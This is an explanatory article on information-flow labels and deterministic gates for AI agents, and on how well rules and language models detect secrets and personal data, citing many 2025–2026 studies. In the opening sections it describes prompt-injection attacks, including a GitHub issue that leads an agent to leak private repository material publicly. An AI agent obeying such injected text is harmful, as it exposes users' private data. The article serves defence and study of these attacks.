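# Can language models be trusted to label sensitive data and untrusted text?

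## What a data label does in a security policy

In computer security, a data label is a mark on a piece of data, such as "secret", "readable by Alice and Bob only" or "from an untrusted source". Software checks the mark to determine what a person or program may do with the data. Most of the theory dates from the 1970s, but it has a new use in AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model reads e-mail, files and web pages and calls functions, known as tools, that send messages, edit files or pay bills. Several research groups attach labels to what an agent reads and use ordinary code to check those labels before the agent acts. Microsoft has done the same in experimental releases since May 2026.

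All of this assumes that the labels are correct. A person or a program has to assign them, and for much everyday text the cheapest option is another language model.

### Why an agent needs limits outside its own judgement

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together make an agent dangerous: reading private data, taking in content that a stranger may have written, and sending information out. A stranger can put an instruction in a web page or an e-mail, a trick called prompt injection, and the agent may obey it, collect the private data and send it to the stranger.

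Prompt injection works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text that came before, whoever wrote it. A database engine can keep a query separate from the values that fill it, which is how programmers learned to stop an older attack called SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never eliminate the vulnerability completely.

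Microsoft's June 2026 article *Information-flow control* describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. A stranger opens an issue (a public bug report) that asks for material from a private repository. An agent working for somebody with access to that repository reads the issue, fetches the material and posts it as a public comment. Better training makes a model harder to fool, but the attacker can keep rewording the request and needs to succeed only once. Damage can also occur without an attacker, since models misread what the user wants and make needless tool calls even when every input is trustworthy, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

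The usual remedy is to ask the user before each risky step. Anthropic tested how well that works with Claude Code, its coding agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic mode, in which a model screens the commands, blocked 89%. So a model can screen commands far better than a bored person can, but it still let through 116 plainly dangerous commands, none of which had been written to get past it.

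David C advises focusing on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do and contain no language model. Microsoft has a similar rule of thumb, which is to assume that an attacker or a mistake can make an agent do anything it can do at the user's request.

### Label, carry along, check

Information-flow control is a safeguard of this kind that relies on labels. Each piece of data that enters the agent gets two labels. The confidentiality label shows how secret the data is or lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. The labels stay with the data, and anything the agent derives from its inputs gets a label computed from the inputs' labels. Before each tool call, a gate made of ordinary code, with no model inside, compares the labels with the policy for that tool and then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

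In the simplest version each label has two levels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write L for public and H for secret, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and order them like this:

L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U

The sign ⊑ means that the level on the right is at least as restrictive as the level on the left. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive level of each kind, which the join sign ⊔ expresses:

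L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U

A summary is secret if any part of the source text is secret, and untrusted if any part came from a stranger. Every piece of data carries a label for trust and another for secrecy, which gives four combinations, from trusted and public (T, L) to untrusted and secret (U, H). An agent working with (U, H) data already has two of Willison's three ingredients. Posting to a public channel would supply the third, so Microsoft's policy for the GitHub case blocks the agent from doing so.

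*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information from one request to the next, traces the confidentiality order to the Bell–LaPadula model, which stops secrets from flowing out to places without clearance. The integrity order goes back to Biba's model, which stops unreliable data from flowing into actions that need reliable inputs.

Organisations need more than two levels of secrecy, so many designs replace "public" and "secret" with a reader list, the set of people who may receive the data. A shorter list is more restrictive, and combined data gets the intersection of its sources' lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. The text could reveal to anyone else the contents of a document they may not read.

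An output takes the worst-case label among its inputs because a language model blends everything in its context, and nobody has a dependable way to tell which inputs shaped which words. This can be stricter than necessary, since a summary may use nothing from the one secret file among its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracing outputs to inputs an open problem and says that for now the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use the same combination rule and prove that as an agent reads more, its label can stay the same or tighten but never loosens by itself. An agent that has read one stranger's e-mail therefore works under an untrusted label from then on, unless a person or some other approved mechanism loosens it.

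Costa and colleagues set out two checks for the gate. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the label on the decision and its inputs is T. The second allows a message only if every recipient is on the reader list of what the message contains. The second check does not stop a prompt injection from influencing the agent, but it limits the harm because no injected instruction can widen the set of people who may read the data.

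### A reply that may not go to Marco

Microsoft's article describes a case with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered e-mails in an inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about those figures but is not yet allowed to see them. The agent reads both e-mails and drafts a reply to Marco.

Priya's message has the reader list {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. The reply draws on both, so its list is

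{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not on that list, so the agent cannot send the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the first list would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

The gate checks only the draft's label. If the draft said only that Alex would answer next week, its label would still be {Alex}, because the model had Priya's figures in its context when it wrote, and the gate would still stop it. The worst-case rule therefore blocks some harmless messages. The gate also enforces incorrect labels. If a labeller had judged the sales preview harmless and put the whole company on its reader list, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent Marco the figures without asking anyone.

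Costa and colleagues tested such a gate, with correct labels, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks and 36 goals for injection attacks. An ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 152 injected attacks with the checks off and none with them on. But the checks also lowered its completion rate without attacks, from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in chat. FIDES, their proposed design, hides untrusted text from the main model where it can. With FIDES, the checks lowered completion less, from 65% to 52.5% in banking and from 63.8% to 47.6% in chat.

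Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates alone understate the method's value. Without labels, a cautious operator has to approve every consequential action, whereas the gate requires human approval only for actions it cannot show to be within policy. On the same benchmark, even basic checks cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

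The zero in the attack column reflects only how well the gate works, though, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so the labels could hardly be wrong. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) deliberately separated the gate from the labels. They built a gate for a synthetic set of clinic documents and ran it on all 2,520 pairings of a requester with a document. It followed the written policy every time, so the remaining source of error is the labels.

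### Who or what assigns the label

A label can come from a person, a fixed rule, the data's recorded origin or a language model.

People can weigh circumstances that the text doesn't mention, and Thornton and colleagues argue that an accountable person should decide who ought to receive a record in any case. But people are slow, and few think about data in these terms. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent products in April 2026 and found none that let users label data as trusted or untrusted. They attribute this more to a mismatch with how users think than to the effort involved. The eight academic designs they reviewed mostly leave labeling to developers, administrators or security specialists.

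A fixed rule searches for a pattern, such as the opening characters shared by access keys of a certain kind. It takes very little computing power and always gives the same result for the same text, but it finds only patterns that someone thought to specify.

Recorded origin means the facts a system keeps about where data came from, such as the sender and recipients of an e-mail or whether a code repository is public. The reader lists in the Priya and Marco case are an example. Origin is a strong basis for a label because the text itself cannot change it. But origin doesn't describe what the data contains, so a password that somebody pastes into a public bug report counts as "public" by origin.

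Plenty of text gets no suitable label from any of these three. For example, a note in a shared folder might mention that the company will close one of its offices in March. It contains no pattern that a rule would catch, the folder's settings may be too loose for such news, and no person has marked it. Designs differ on how to treat unmarked data. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental release that treats data from a tool that nobody labelled as trusted and public, a default that Microsoft says it may tighten. Kravchenko and colleagues treat such data as "unknown". In their design, when a check needs the missing label, an approved component has to supply one within a limit fixed in advance, or the check fails.

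A language model can read the note and recognise an unannounced closure as sensitive, and it can check every file in the folder so that nobody has to read them all. Thornton and colleagues call it the obvious shortcut to have a model label each document once, in advance, and let the gate enforce the result. They also point out that this moves the model inside the security boundary, because the gate acts on whatever label the model wrote. A model used only as an assistant stays outside the boundary, where the gate can block its mistakes.

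### Counting a labeller's mistakes

A labeller can make two kinds of error. If it marks sensitive data as harmless, the gate releases something it should have withheld, which Thornton and colleagues call a privacy violation. If it marks harmless data as sensitive, the gate refuses something it should have allowed, which is an over-block. Three measures distinguish these errors. Suppose a labeller goes through 1,000 documents, of which 100 are truly sensitive.

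| | Labelled sensitive | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly sensitive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Suppose a labeller checks 1,000 documents, 100 of which are sensitive. It flags 120 documents, and 90 of those are sensitive. Its recall, the share of sensitive documents that it flags, is 90% (90 of 100). Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are sensitive, is 75% (90 of 120). Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that it flags, is 3.3% (30 of 900). Its overall accuracy is 96%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a labeller that called every document harmless would score 90% without finding any sensitive ones.

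Precision also depends on how rare sensitive data is. If the same labeller processes 100,000 documents that include the same 100 sensitive ones, it still finds 90 of them but raises 3,330 false alarms. Precision drops from 75% to under 3%, even though recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged. Precision measured on a test set with a high share of sensitive documents is therefore a poor guide to precision in an ordinary file store.

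The combination rule makes false alarms worse. If an agent reads 20 harmless documents, each with a 3.3% chance of a wrong flag, it has roughly an even chance of encountering at least one wrong flag (if the errors are independent), and a single one restricts everything the agent writes afterwards. Missed items cause a different problem, because the gate has no information besides the label. If the ten missed documents in the table are labeled "public", the gate will treat them as public each time an agent opens them. The same measures apply to integrity labels, with "untrusted" in place of "sensitive", and a miss there means that a stranger's text can influence a consequential action.

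The gate's check is deterministic, so the same label, request and policy always give the same answer. If a language model assigned the label, is it good enough for that kind of data, even when the data's author wants a different label?

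## Rule-based tools, and what a language model adds in finding passwords and keys

Organisations were scanning e-mail, files and network traffic for sensitive data long before language models existed. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools do this with fixed rules, and they block, mask or report what they find. A DLP tool is both a labeller and a gate, because it labels data as sensitive and then acts on the label. A language model is worth its extra cost only if it labels better than these rules. Passwords and keys are a demanding test for a language model, because many have a fixed format that a rule can describe exactly.

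### How a rule reaches a decision

To find a payment card number in a customer's e-mail, a rule-based tool first looks for a pattern, written as a regular expression, or regex, which is a compact formula for a class of strings. A regex for US social security numbers matches groups of three, two and four digits joined by hyphens. One for card numbers might match any run of 13 to 19 digits, but order numbers and parcel codes can also fit that pattern.

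A checksum removes many of these. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the whole number passes an arithmetic test, the Luhn check. Starting at the last digit and moving left, the tool doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For the short number 47258, the check works like this:

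| Digit | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling every second digit | 4 | 14 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| After subtracting 9 where needed | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The total is 4 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 8 = 20, so the number passes. Swapping the 2 and the 5 gives 47528, which fails because its total is 26. Only one final digit works for any given opening digits, so the check rejects about nine in ten random numbers. The check can't distinguish a live card number from a sample number in a manual. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) treats matches that pass a checksum as high-confidence in its leak measurements and doesn't count matches that rest on a pattern alone.

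Rules can also use nearby words as evidence. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule that matches a date only when it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it doesn't match years of employment. Their rule for US postcodes requires a two-letter state code before the digits.

If the organisation already holds the sensitive data, the tool can search for the data itself. Yashwant and colleagues' system already had the name of each résumé's owner, so their tool searches the résumé for the full name and for each part of it. For large collections, a tool can store fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each record or passage, and compare them with codes computed from outgoing text. This way, the scanner needs no readable copy of the data. Fingerprints work well on copied text, but a reworded passage produces different codes.

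Many tools combine the evidence into a score and act only if it exceeds a threshold. For example, a tool might give a nine-digit number a score of 0.3 for its shape and 0.7 if the words "social security" appear nearby, and act on anything above 0.5. A lower threshold finds more sensitive data but raises more false alarms. Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data, uses such scores, and Yashwant and colleagues set its threshold at 0.4.

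The last step is to act on what the check finds. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that carries PayPal's millions of daily requests to language models. For use cases that need data loss prevention (DLP), PayPal can set the gateway to block a request that contains sensitive data, redact the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the reply. Redaction can stop the model from doing its task, since it can't apply an age limit to a masked date of birth. If the check for sensitive data can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request.

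Because the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another, PayPal's detector combines pattern rules with a model that the company trained for this task and runs itself. Sasidharan and colleagues say the system reduces the exposure of sensitive values but does not guarantee that none will leak.

### What fixed rules do well

A rule gives the same verdict on the same text every time, whereas a language model can change its verdict, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its output. Ogundoyin and Ikram found a case in which two calls to the same model with identical text produced different verdicts.

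Rules are also easy to inspect and repair. If a rule flags something wrongly, an auditor can find and read that rule. Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found only 19.6% of local phone numbers until they added a rule for that format, which raised the share to 99.3%. Changing a model's prompt or training might have fixed the same problem, but it could also have changed how the model labeled everything else.

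Rules are also far faster. Yashwant and colleagues compared four ways of removing personal data from text before it reaches a language model, using 100 synthetic résumés that contained 900 pieces of personal data. One design used only regexes. Another used Presidio, which runs on spaCy, an open-source library with a small model for recognising names. A hybrid used Presidio for names and regexes for everything else, and a "fast hybrid" ran spaCy's name finder directly rather than through Presidio. All four also searched for the résumé owner's name.

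| Design | Median time per résumé | Start-up time | Personal data found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex only | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms | 88.9% |
| Presidio | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms | 100% |
| Hybrid | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms | 100% |
| Fast hybrid | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms | 100% |

The regexes missed 100 items, the referee's name in each résumé. The system had not been given those names in advance, and they have no fixed format. Every design kept all 600 business terms that were supposed to stay, but the three designs with a name finder did so only because the researchers had given them a list of words to ignore. Without the list, spaCy labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

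The perfect scores are weak evidence of performance on real documents, because the résumés averaged 523 characters, shared one layout and drew on only five referee names. The researchers expect every design to miss some items in messier text. The timings are more informative. Even Presidio added only 0.41% to the wait, because the language model that received the text took a median of 9,120 ms to answer.

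The gap in speed is far wider when the labelling is done by a modern large language model, which is much bigger than the name finder in that test. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) measured 0.2 ms per document for a set of 48 regexes and 4.4 seconds for a model with 27 billion parameters. At those speeds, processing a million documents one at a time would take about three minutes with the regexes and 51 days with the model. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $10 per thousand documents. One way to save most of that time and money is to search everything with rules and use the model only on what they find. Most of the research on passwords and keys does this.

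### Why secret scanners raise so many false alarms

A secret is a credential such as a password, an API key (a code that lets one program use another's services) or the private half of an encryption key pair. Developers sometimes leave secrets in their code by mistake, and anyone who can read the code can then use them. TruffleHog and Gitleaks, two open-source scanners, search for known formats, such as the letters AKIA at the start of an Amazon cloud access key. Scanners also look for high-entropy strings, whose characters are hard to predict, as in a randomly generated key.

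Many harmless strings fit these descriptions. Git, which most developers use to store their code, identifies every saved change by a long string called a commit hash, which looks as random as a key. Manuals contain sample database addresses with the words "username" and "password" in place of real credentials, and test files contain dummy keys in the correct format.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, measured how often rule-based tools raise false alarms. They ran TruffleHog on public repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Gitee, a Chinese hosting site, and it reported about 4.4 million hits. Two security specialists reviewed a random sample of 2,000, and a third settled their disagreements. Fewer than 3.4% of the sample were genuine secrets. TruffleHog's rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4% of the hits, and many of these were commit hashes or default settings. In ten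 popular projects with few real leaks, TruffleHog raised 370 false alarms and Gitleaks raised 635.

A gate that acted on every such hit would stop an agent from sharing a lot of ordinary code. People reviewing the hits would see 28 false alarms for each real secret and would probably soon stop looking carefully.

### A model as a second check

A person reviewing a hit looks at the surrounding code. A key in a tutorial under the heading "Example" is probably a dummy, and one in a payment program's settings file is probably real. A language model can make the same judgement.

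*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on SecretBench, a public collection of 97,479 candidates that 761 regexes had found in 818 GitHub repositories. People had checked every candidate by hand and found that 15,084 (15.5%) were real secrets. For the test, the researchers selected 3,000 candidates, half real and half harmless. They gave each model a candidate with about 200 characters of surrounding code and asked whether it was a secret.

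GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.843 with no examples in its prompt and 0.939 with several. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model from Meta, scored only 0.41 without examples, close to guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on 24,000 labelled candidates, and its F1 rose to 0.985. It found 1,463 of the 1,500 secrets and raised four false alarms on the 1,500 harmless strings. It took 0.19 seconds per candidate on one high-end graphics card, so it could process all of SecretBench in a little over five hours. An organisation can run a model of this size on its own machines, which avoids sending possible passwords to an outside company.

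Some of the 37 misses came from differing definitions. For example, SecretBench labels certain public keys as sensitive, but the model did not. Others occurred because private keys were too long for the model's input limit, and doubling the limit reduced those errors. In a few cases, the model labeled the same string differently when it appeared in different contexts.

Rahman and colleagues accept a few misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. That suits a tool that warns developers, but it is riskier when a gate relies on the label, because the gate will release a missed key without warning anyone. The researchers also praise the model for not flagging a login function that contained the username "user123" and the password "password", reasoning that real secrets are more complex. But even a weak password is a secret if it opens a live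 account.

The Argus system, which Wang and colleagues built on GPT-4o, examines the string itself, then the surrounding text, and then the rest of the project. The last step helps when a private key is alone in a file, with no surrounding text to examine. If a payment program refers to that file, the key is probably in use. On 97 cases from real repositories, 57 of them genuine leaks, Argus had a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 94.6%. The whole test cost $2.21.

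*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) also reports an F1 of 0.985, but for an easier task. Biringa and Kul used GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, to turn credentials into lists of numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers. GPT-2 did better, with an average F1 of 0.973 over five random splits of the data. They compare this with 0.858 for CredSweeper, a scanner that combines patterns, filters and machine learning.

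The two scores measure different things. Biringa and Kul describe a classifier that sorts credentials into eight types, such as passwords and private keys, and has no category for "not a secret". CredSweeper's score comes from the benchmark's published results, where a scanner had to find 4,583 real credentials in more than 19 million lines of text. The study therefore shows that GPT-2 can tell a password from a private key, but not that it finds secrets better than CredSweeper.

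### What a balanced test leaves out

Half of the 3,000 candidates in the Llama test were real secrets. In the TruffleHog sample, fewer than one in 29 were. As in the earlier example of 100,000 documents, precision falls with that share. If p is the share of candidates that are real, r is the labeller's recall and f is its false-positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this formula to the published results, with p set to 3.4%.

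| Labeller | Precision in its own test | Precision if 3.4% of candidates are real |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone, on the Llama test set | 50% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o with several examples | 93% | about 33% |
| Argus | 96% | about 40% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | about 93% |

These estimates assume that each labeller makes errors at the same rate on the new mix, which may not hold. The figure for Argus is especially rough because it is based on two false alarms among 40 harmless strings. Still, labellers that score almost equally well on a balanced test can differ greatly in use. GPT-4o would raise about two false alarms for every real secret it found, while the fine-tuned Llama would raise about one for every 13 real secrets. Even GPT-4o would be a large improvement on 28 false alarms per secret. Rahman and colleagues also trained Llama on a more realistic mix, in which about 16% of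 the candidates were real. Its F1 dropped only slightly, to 0.973, but they tested that version on the balanced set too.

The test set also leaves out any secret that regexes missed in the original repositories, because regexes found every candidate in it. Their recall on this test is therefore 100% by construction. A model that checks candidates can discard false alarms but cannot add a secret that the regexes missed, so the whole system's recall is the regexes' recall multiplied by the model's.

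Recent tests suggest that patterns miss many credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on production web applications containing 194 known credentials. TruffleHog found 71 of them and raised eight false alarms, for a precision of 89.9% and a recall of 36.6%. If the fine-tuned Llama had checked those findings with its usual recall of 97.5%, the combined recall would have been 0.366 × 0.975, or 35.7%. The best scanner in the test, SecretSifter, examines applications as they run and had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 86.3%.

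TruffleHog's precision was far higher here than in the Argus sample, where more than 96% of its hits were false. Many of those false hits came from two rules that wrongly flagged commit hashes, so a scanner's precision on one collection of text doesn't reliably predict its precision on another.

A pattern can miss a valid credential because of the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) varied only the character directly after a credential. Sixteen characters are common in that position in real code, and Gitleaks missed valid credentials followed by eight of them. TruffleHog never found an Amazon access key that appeared alone, but it always found one when the matching secret key was also present.

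Some secrets don't match any pattern. Agents use add-on packages called skills, which contain instructions in ordinary language as well as code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a credential can sit in those instructions, or that a program can print one, which puts it in the agent's context. Existing detectors don't cover these routes. For instance, a note might say that the password for the test server is the office dog's name followed by the year. A person would recognise that as a secret, and a language model might too, but a regex would not. A model that only checks candidates found by a regex would therefore never receive it.

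### How GitHub uses patterns and models

A model has to read the text itself to find unstructured secrets such as passwords. GitHub has offered this kind of detection since 2024. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* explains that the company uses AI to search for these secrets and patterns to search for keys with a known format.

GitHub trusts AI detection less than rule-based detection. GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024) says that passwords found by AI appear in a separate list of alerts and do not trigger push protection, which stops developers from uploading code that contains a secret. GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024), published three months later, says that more than 350,000 repositories had enabled the feature and that its alerts still went to a tab marked "Experimental".

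Patterns can block an upload if they are reliable enough. *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*, an article on DevOps.com, reports that push protection is now on by default for 39 types of token, and that GitHub does this only for patterns that don't raise excessive false alarms. In effect, a password found by the model went to a person for review instead.

GitHub also tried GPT-4 as a second check on the first model's findings, according to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for developers. After this and other changes, GitHub's tests showed far fewer false alarms and little effect on the detection of real passwords. The company had good reason to want fewer alerts, since it had taken nine months to clear more than 20,000 of them across 15,000 of its own repositories.

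### Comparisons beyond passwords and keys

Credentials are among the easier things for rules to find. Dobrovolskyi tested how well 48 regexes and a fine-tuned model could categorize 1,000 synthetic documents of seven kinds. The regexes cover patterns such as key prefixes, card numbers, social security numbers and known attack strings. The model is a version of Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and is the core of a document scanner called TorchSight.

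| Category | 48 regexes | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Harmless | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| Personal data | 52.0% | 100% |
| Financial | 48.0% | 100% |
| Malicious | 38.0% | 95.3% |
| Medical | 0% | 68.0% |
| Confidential | 0% | 100% |
| All documents | 52.7% | 95.0% |

The language model scored 12 points higher than the regexes on credentials and 100 points higher on confidential documents, such as military orders, which no regex in the set could recognise. It did poorly on medical documents, but it labelled all 32 that it got wrong as personal data or confidential, so a gate that only separates sensitive from harmless would still have protected them.

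The benchmark favours the fine-tuned model because Dobrovolskyi built it along with the system and the training data. GPT-4 wrote more than half of the training examples, and the test used the same prompt as the training. The model was 93.8% accurate on 500 documents from public collections, but that set contains no credential, financial or confidential categories. Two reviewers rechecked a sample of 200 documents from both sets, corrected the labels and removed five ambiguous documents. The model was 90.8% accurate on the rest.

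The test also included four general-purpose commercial models from 2025, which received only a prompt. They labelled between 99.3% and 100% of the credential documents correctly, better than the fine-tuned model. But they wrongly flagged between 22% and 63% of the harmless documents, more than the regexes (about 13%) or the fine-tuned model (2%). Newer models, or prompts written for each model, might do better.

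Ogundoyin and Ikram found a similar divide in systems where several agents work together. Their detector, part of the RECONS system, has three tiers. The first uses rules and a name finder, and the second uses a more flexible model that recognises names and other entities. The third uses a language model, Mistral Small 24B, to judge whether a text reveals something sensitive by paraphrasing it. Before any tuning, they tested the first two tiers on 3,262 items that those tiers should have found.

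These tiers found 85.0% of the items that are sensitive because of the value itself, such as names and addresses. They found 65.1% of the items with a recognisable format, such as account numbers and dates of birth, and 73.0% after the researchers added missing rules. They found only 36.0% of the items that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. The language model did much better on a small sample, where it recognised 39 of 40 sensitive items and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones.

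The whole system was less successful. In the final test, on scenarios the researchers had held back, 55.7% of the items that depend on meaning still reached an agent that was not allowed to have them. Across all types of item, 29.25% did, and the detector had not flagged 95.5% of those.

Part of the explanation is that the language model reads messages, logs and other prose, but not the arguments that an agent passes to a tool. Before tuning, the first two tiers found 85.3% of the items with a recognisable format in messages between agents, but only 39.2% of such items in tool arguments. A gate has to check those arguments before it lets an agent send an e-mail or post a comment.

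## How accurately models find personal data

Personally identifiable information (PII) is harder to describe with rules than passwords and keys. An e-mail address has a fixed format, but a surname or a sentence about somebody's illness doesn't. A PII detector usually has to mark the exact stretch of text, called a span, and name its type, so that another tool can mask the span and leave the rest readable.

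### Three kinds of detector

A prompted general model is a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, instructed to list all the personal data in a text. It needs no special training, and an operator can change what counts as personal data by editing the prompt. These models count characters unreliably, so they return the words they found, and ordinary code searches the text to locate them. If the model alters a character while copying, the search fails and the system loses the item.

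A zero-shot span finder is a much smaller model that receives a list of category names along with the text. "Zero-shot" means it can look for a category without having trained on examples of it. GLiNER, an open model of this kind, looks for spans of text that fit names such as "phone number" or "person name". Hsu and Berlin (2026) point out in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that popular versions process the category names again with every text, so a more detailed category description slows down every check.

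A fine-tuned token classifier is faster but lacks that flexibility. It tags every token in a single pass instead of generating text, and its categories are fixed in training. In April, OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter as a free download. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token, so it can run on a laptop. Its eight categories are names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* has a similar design, with about 600 million parameters and nine categories.

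### How Privacy Filter turns tags into spans

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe how the company built the classifier. They started with a small model that predicted the next token, replaced its output layer with one that scores tags, and let each token draw on the text after it as well as before it. Then they trained it on labelled examples.

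Each tag combines a category with a position: B for the beginning of a span, I for inside, E for the end and S for a span of a single token. O marks everything outside a span. Eight categories with four positions each, plus O, make 33 possible tags. If every word were one token, the correct tags for a short sentence would be:

| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
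| B-person | E-person | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

Taking the highest-scoring tag for each token separately can give impossible results, such as a name that begins and never ends. Privacy Filter therefore scores whole sequences of tags. Leaving aside small terms for the first and last tag, the score of a sequence y is

score(y) = Σ s(t, yₜ) + Σ b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

Here s(t, yₜ) is the model's score for tag yₜ at token t, and b is a bonus or penalty for moving from one tag to the next. The Viterbi algorithm finds the permitted sequence with the highest total without trying every one. Suppose B-person scores highest for "Ben" and O scores slightly higher than any other tag for "Morgan". O can't directly follow B, so the algorithm might mark "Ben" alone or "Ben Morgan" as a name, depending on which sequence has the higher total.

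The bonuses and penalties also set the operating point, the balance between recall and precision. If an operator adjusts them to favor starting and continuing spans, the filter marks more and longer spans, so it misses less personal data but masks more harmless text. Favoring staying at O has the opposite effect. A prompted model has no comparable setting, so its operator can only reword the instructions and measure again.

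### Five detectors on the same thousand records

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of model with Presidio, the rule-based tool with a small name finder. The researchers had a language model write fictional e-mails, chat logs, support tickets and other records. The final set has 13,427 records in 25 languages, with 324,078 marked items of 51 types. They ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records, 40 in each language.

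| Detector | Kind | F1, overlapping spans | F1, exact spans | Recall on the most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Rules and name finder | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Zero-shot span finder | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | Token classifier | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted model | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted model | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

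The main score counts a detection as correct if it overlaps a marked item of the same type. The prompted models came first in all 25 languages, and Presidio came last in all of them, including English.

Even the best F1, 0.636, is well below the scores above 0.9 in tests of secret detection, partly because REDACT is strict. A detector has to choose the right type out of 51, and the benchmark marks a full name three times, as a full name, a given name and a family name. A detector that finds "John Smith" and reports it once misses two items out of three. Neither kind of mistake matters for a gate that only checks whether a document contains personal data. Exact boundaries don't matter for such a gate either, but they do for a tool that masks text, and Privacy Filter's score fell by two thirds when Vats and colleagues required them.

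Recall by sensitivity tier is more useful for judging a labeller. REDACT's highest tier contains religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, criminal offences, health details and dates of birth. The middle tier contains names, passport numbers and account numbers, and the lowest contains details such as city and job title. Presidio found 23% of the items in the lowest tier and 7% in the highest. Most details in the highest tier have no fixed format, so rules fail on them as they did on confidential documents. The other four detectors all did best on the highest tier.

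Vats and colleagues warn that this result may be partly due to the synthetic text, which tends to state a person's religion or illness in plain words. Their human checkers also disagreed more about an item's tier than about its type or boundaries. Privacy Filter's 0.57 also calls for caution, because it comes largely from the broad account-number category. The filter has no category for religion or health, so an organisation that wanted one would have to retrain it.

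REDACT also records whether an item appears in full, in part (such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number) or in masked form. Presidio found 23% of the complete items, 2% of the partial ones and 7% of the masked ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%, and both found a smaller share of the masked ones. The masked group includes both placeholders such as "[NAME]", which reveal nothing, and text garbled by scanning, which a reader can often still make out. Low recall on this group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that personal data leaks.

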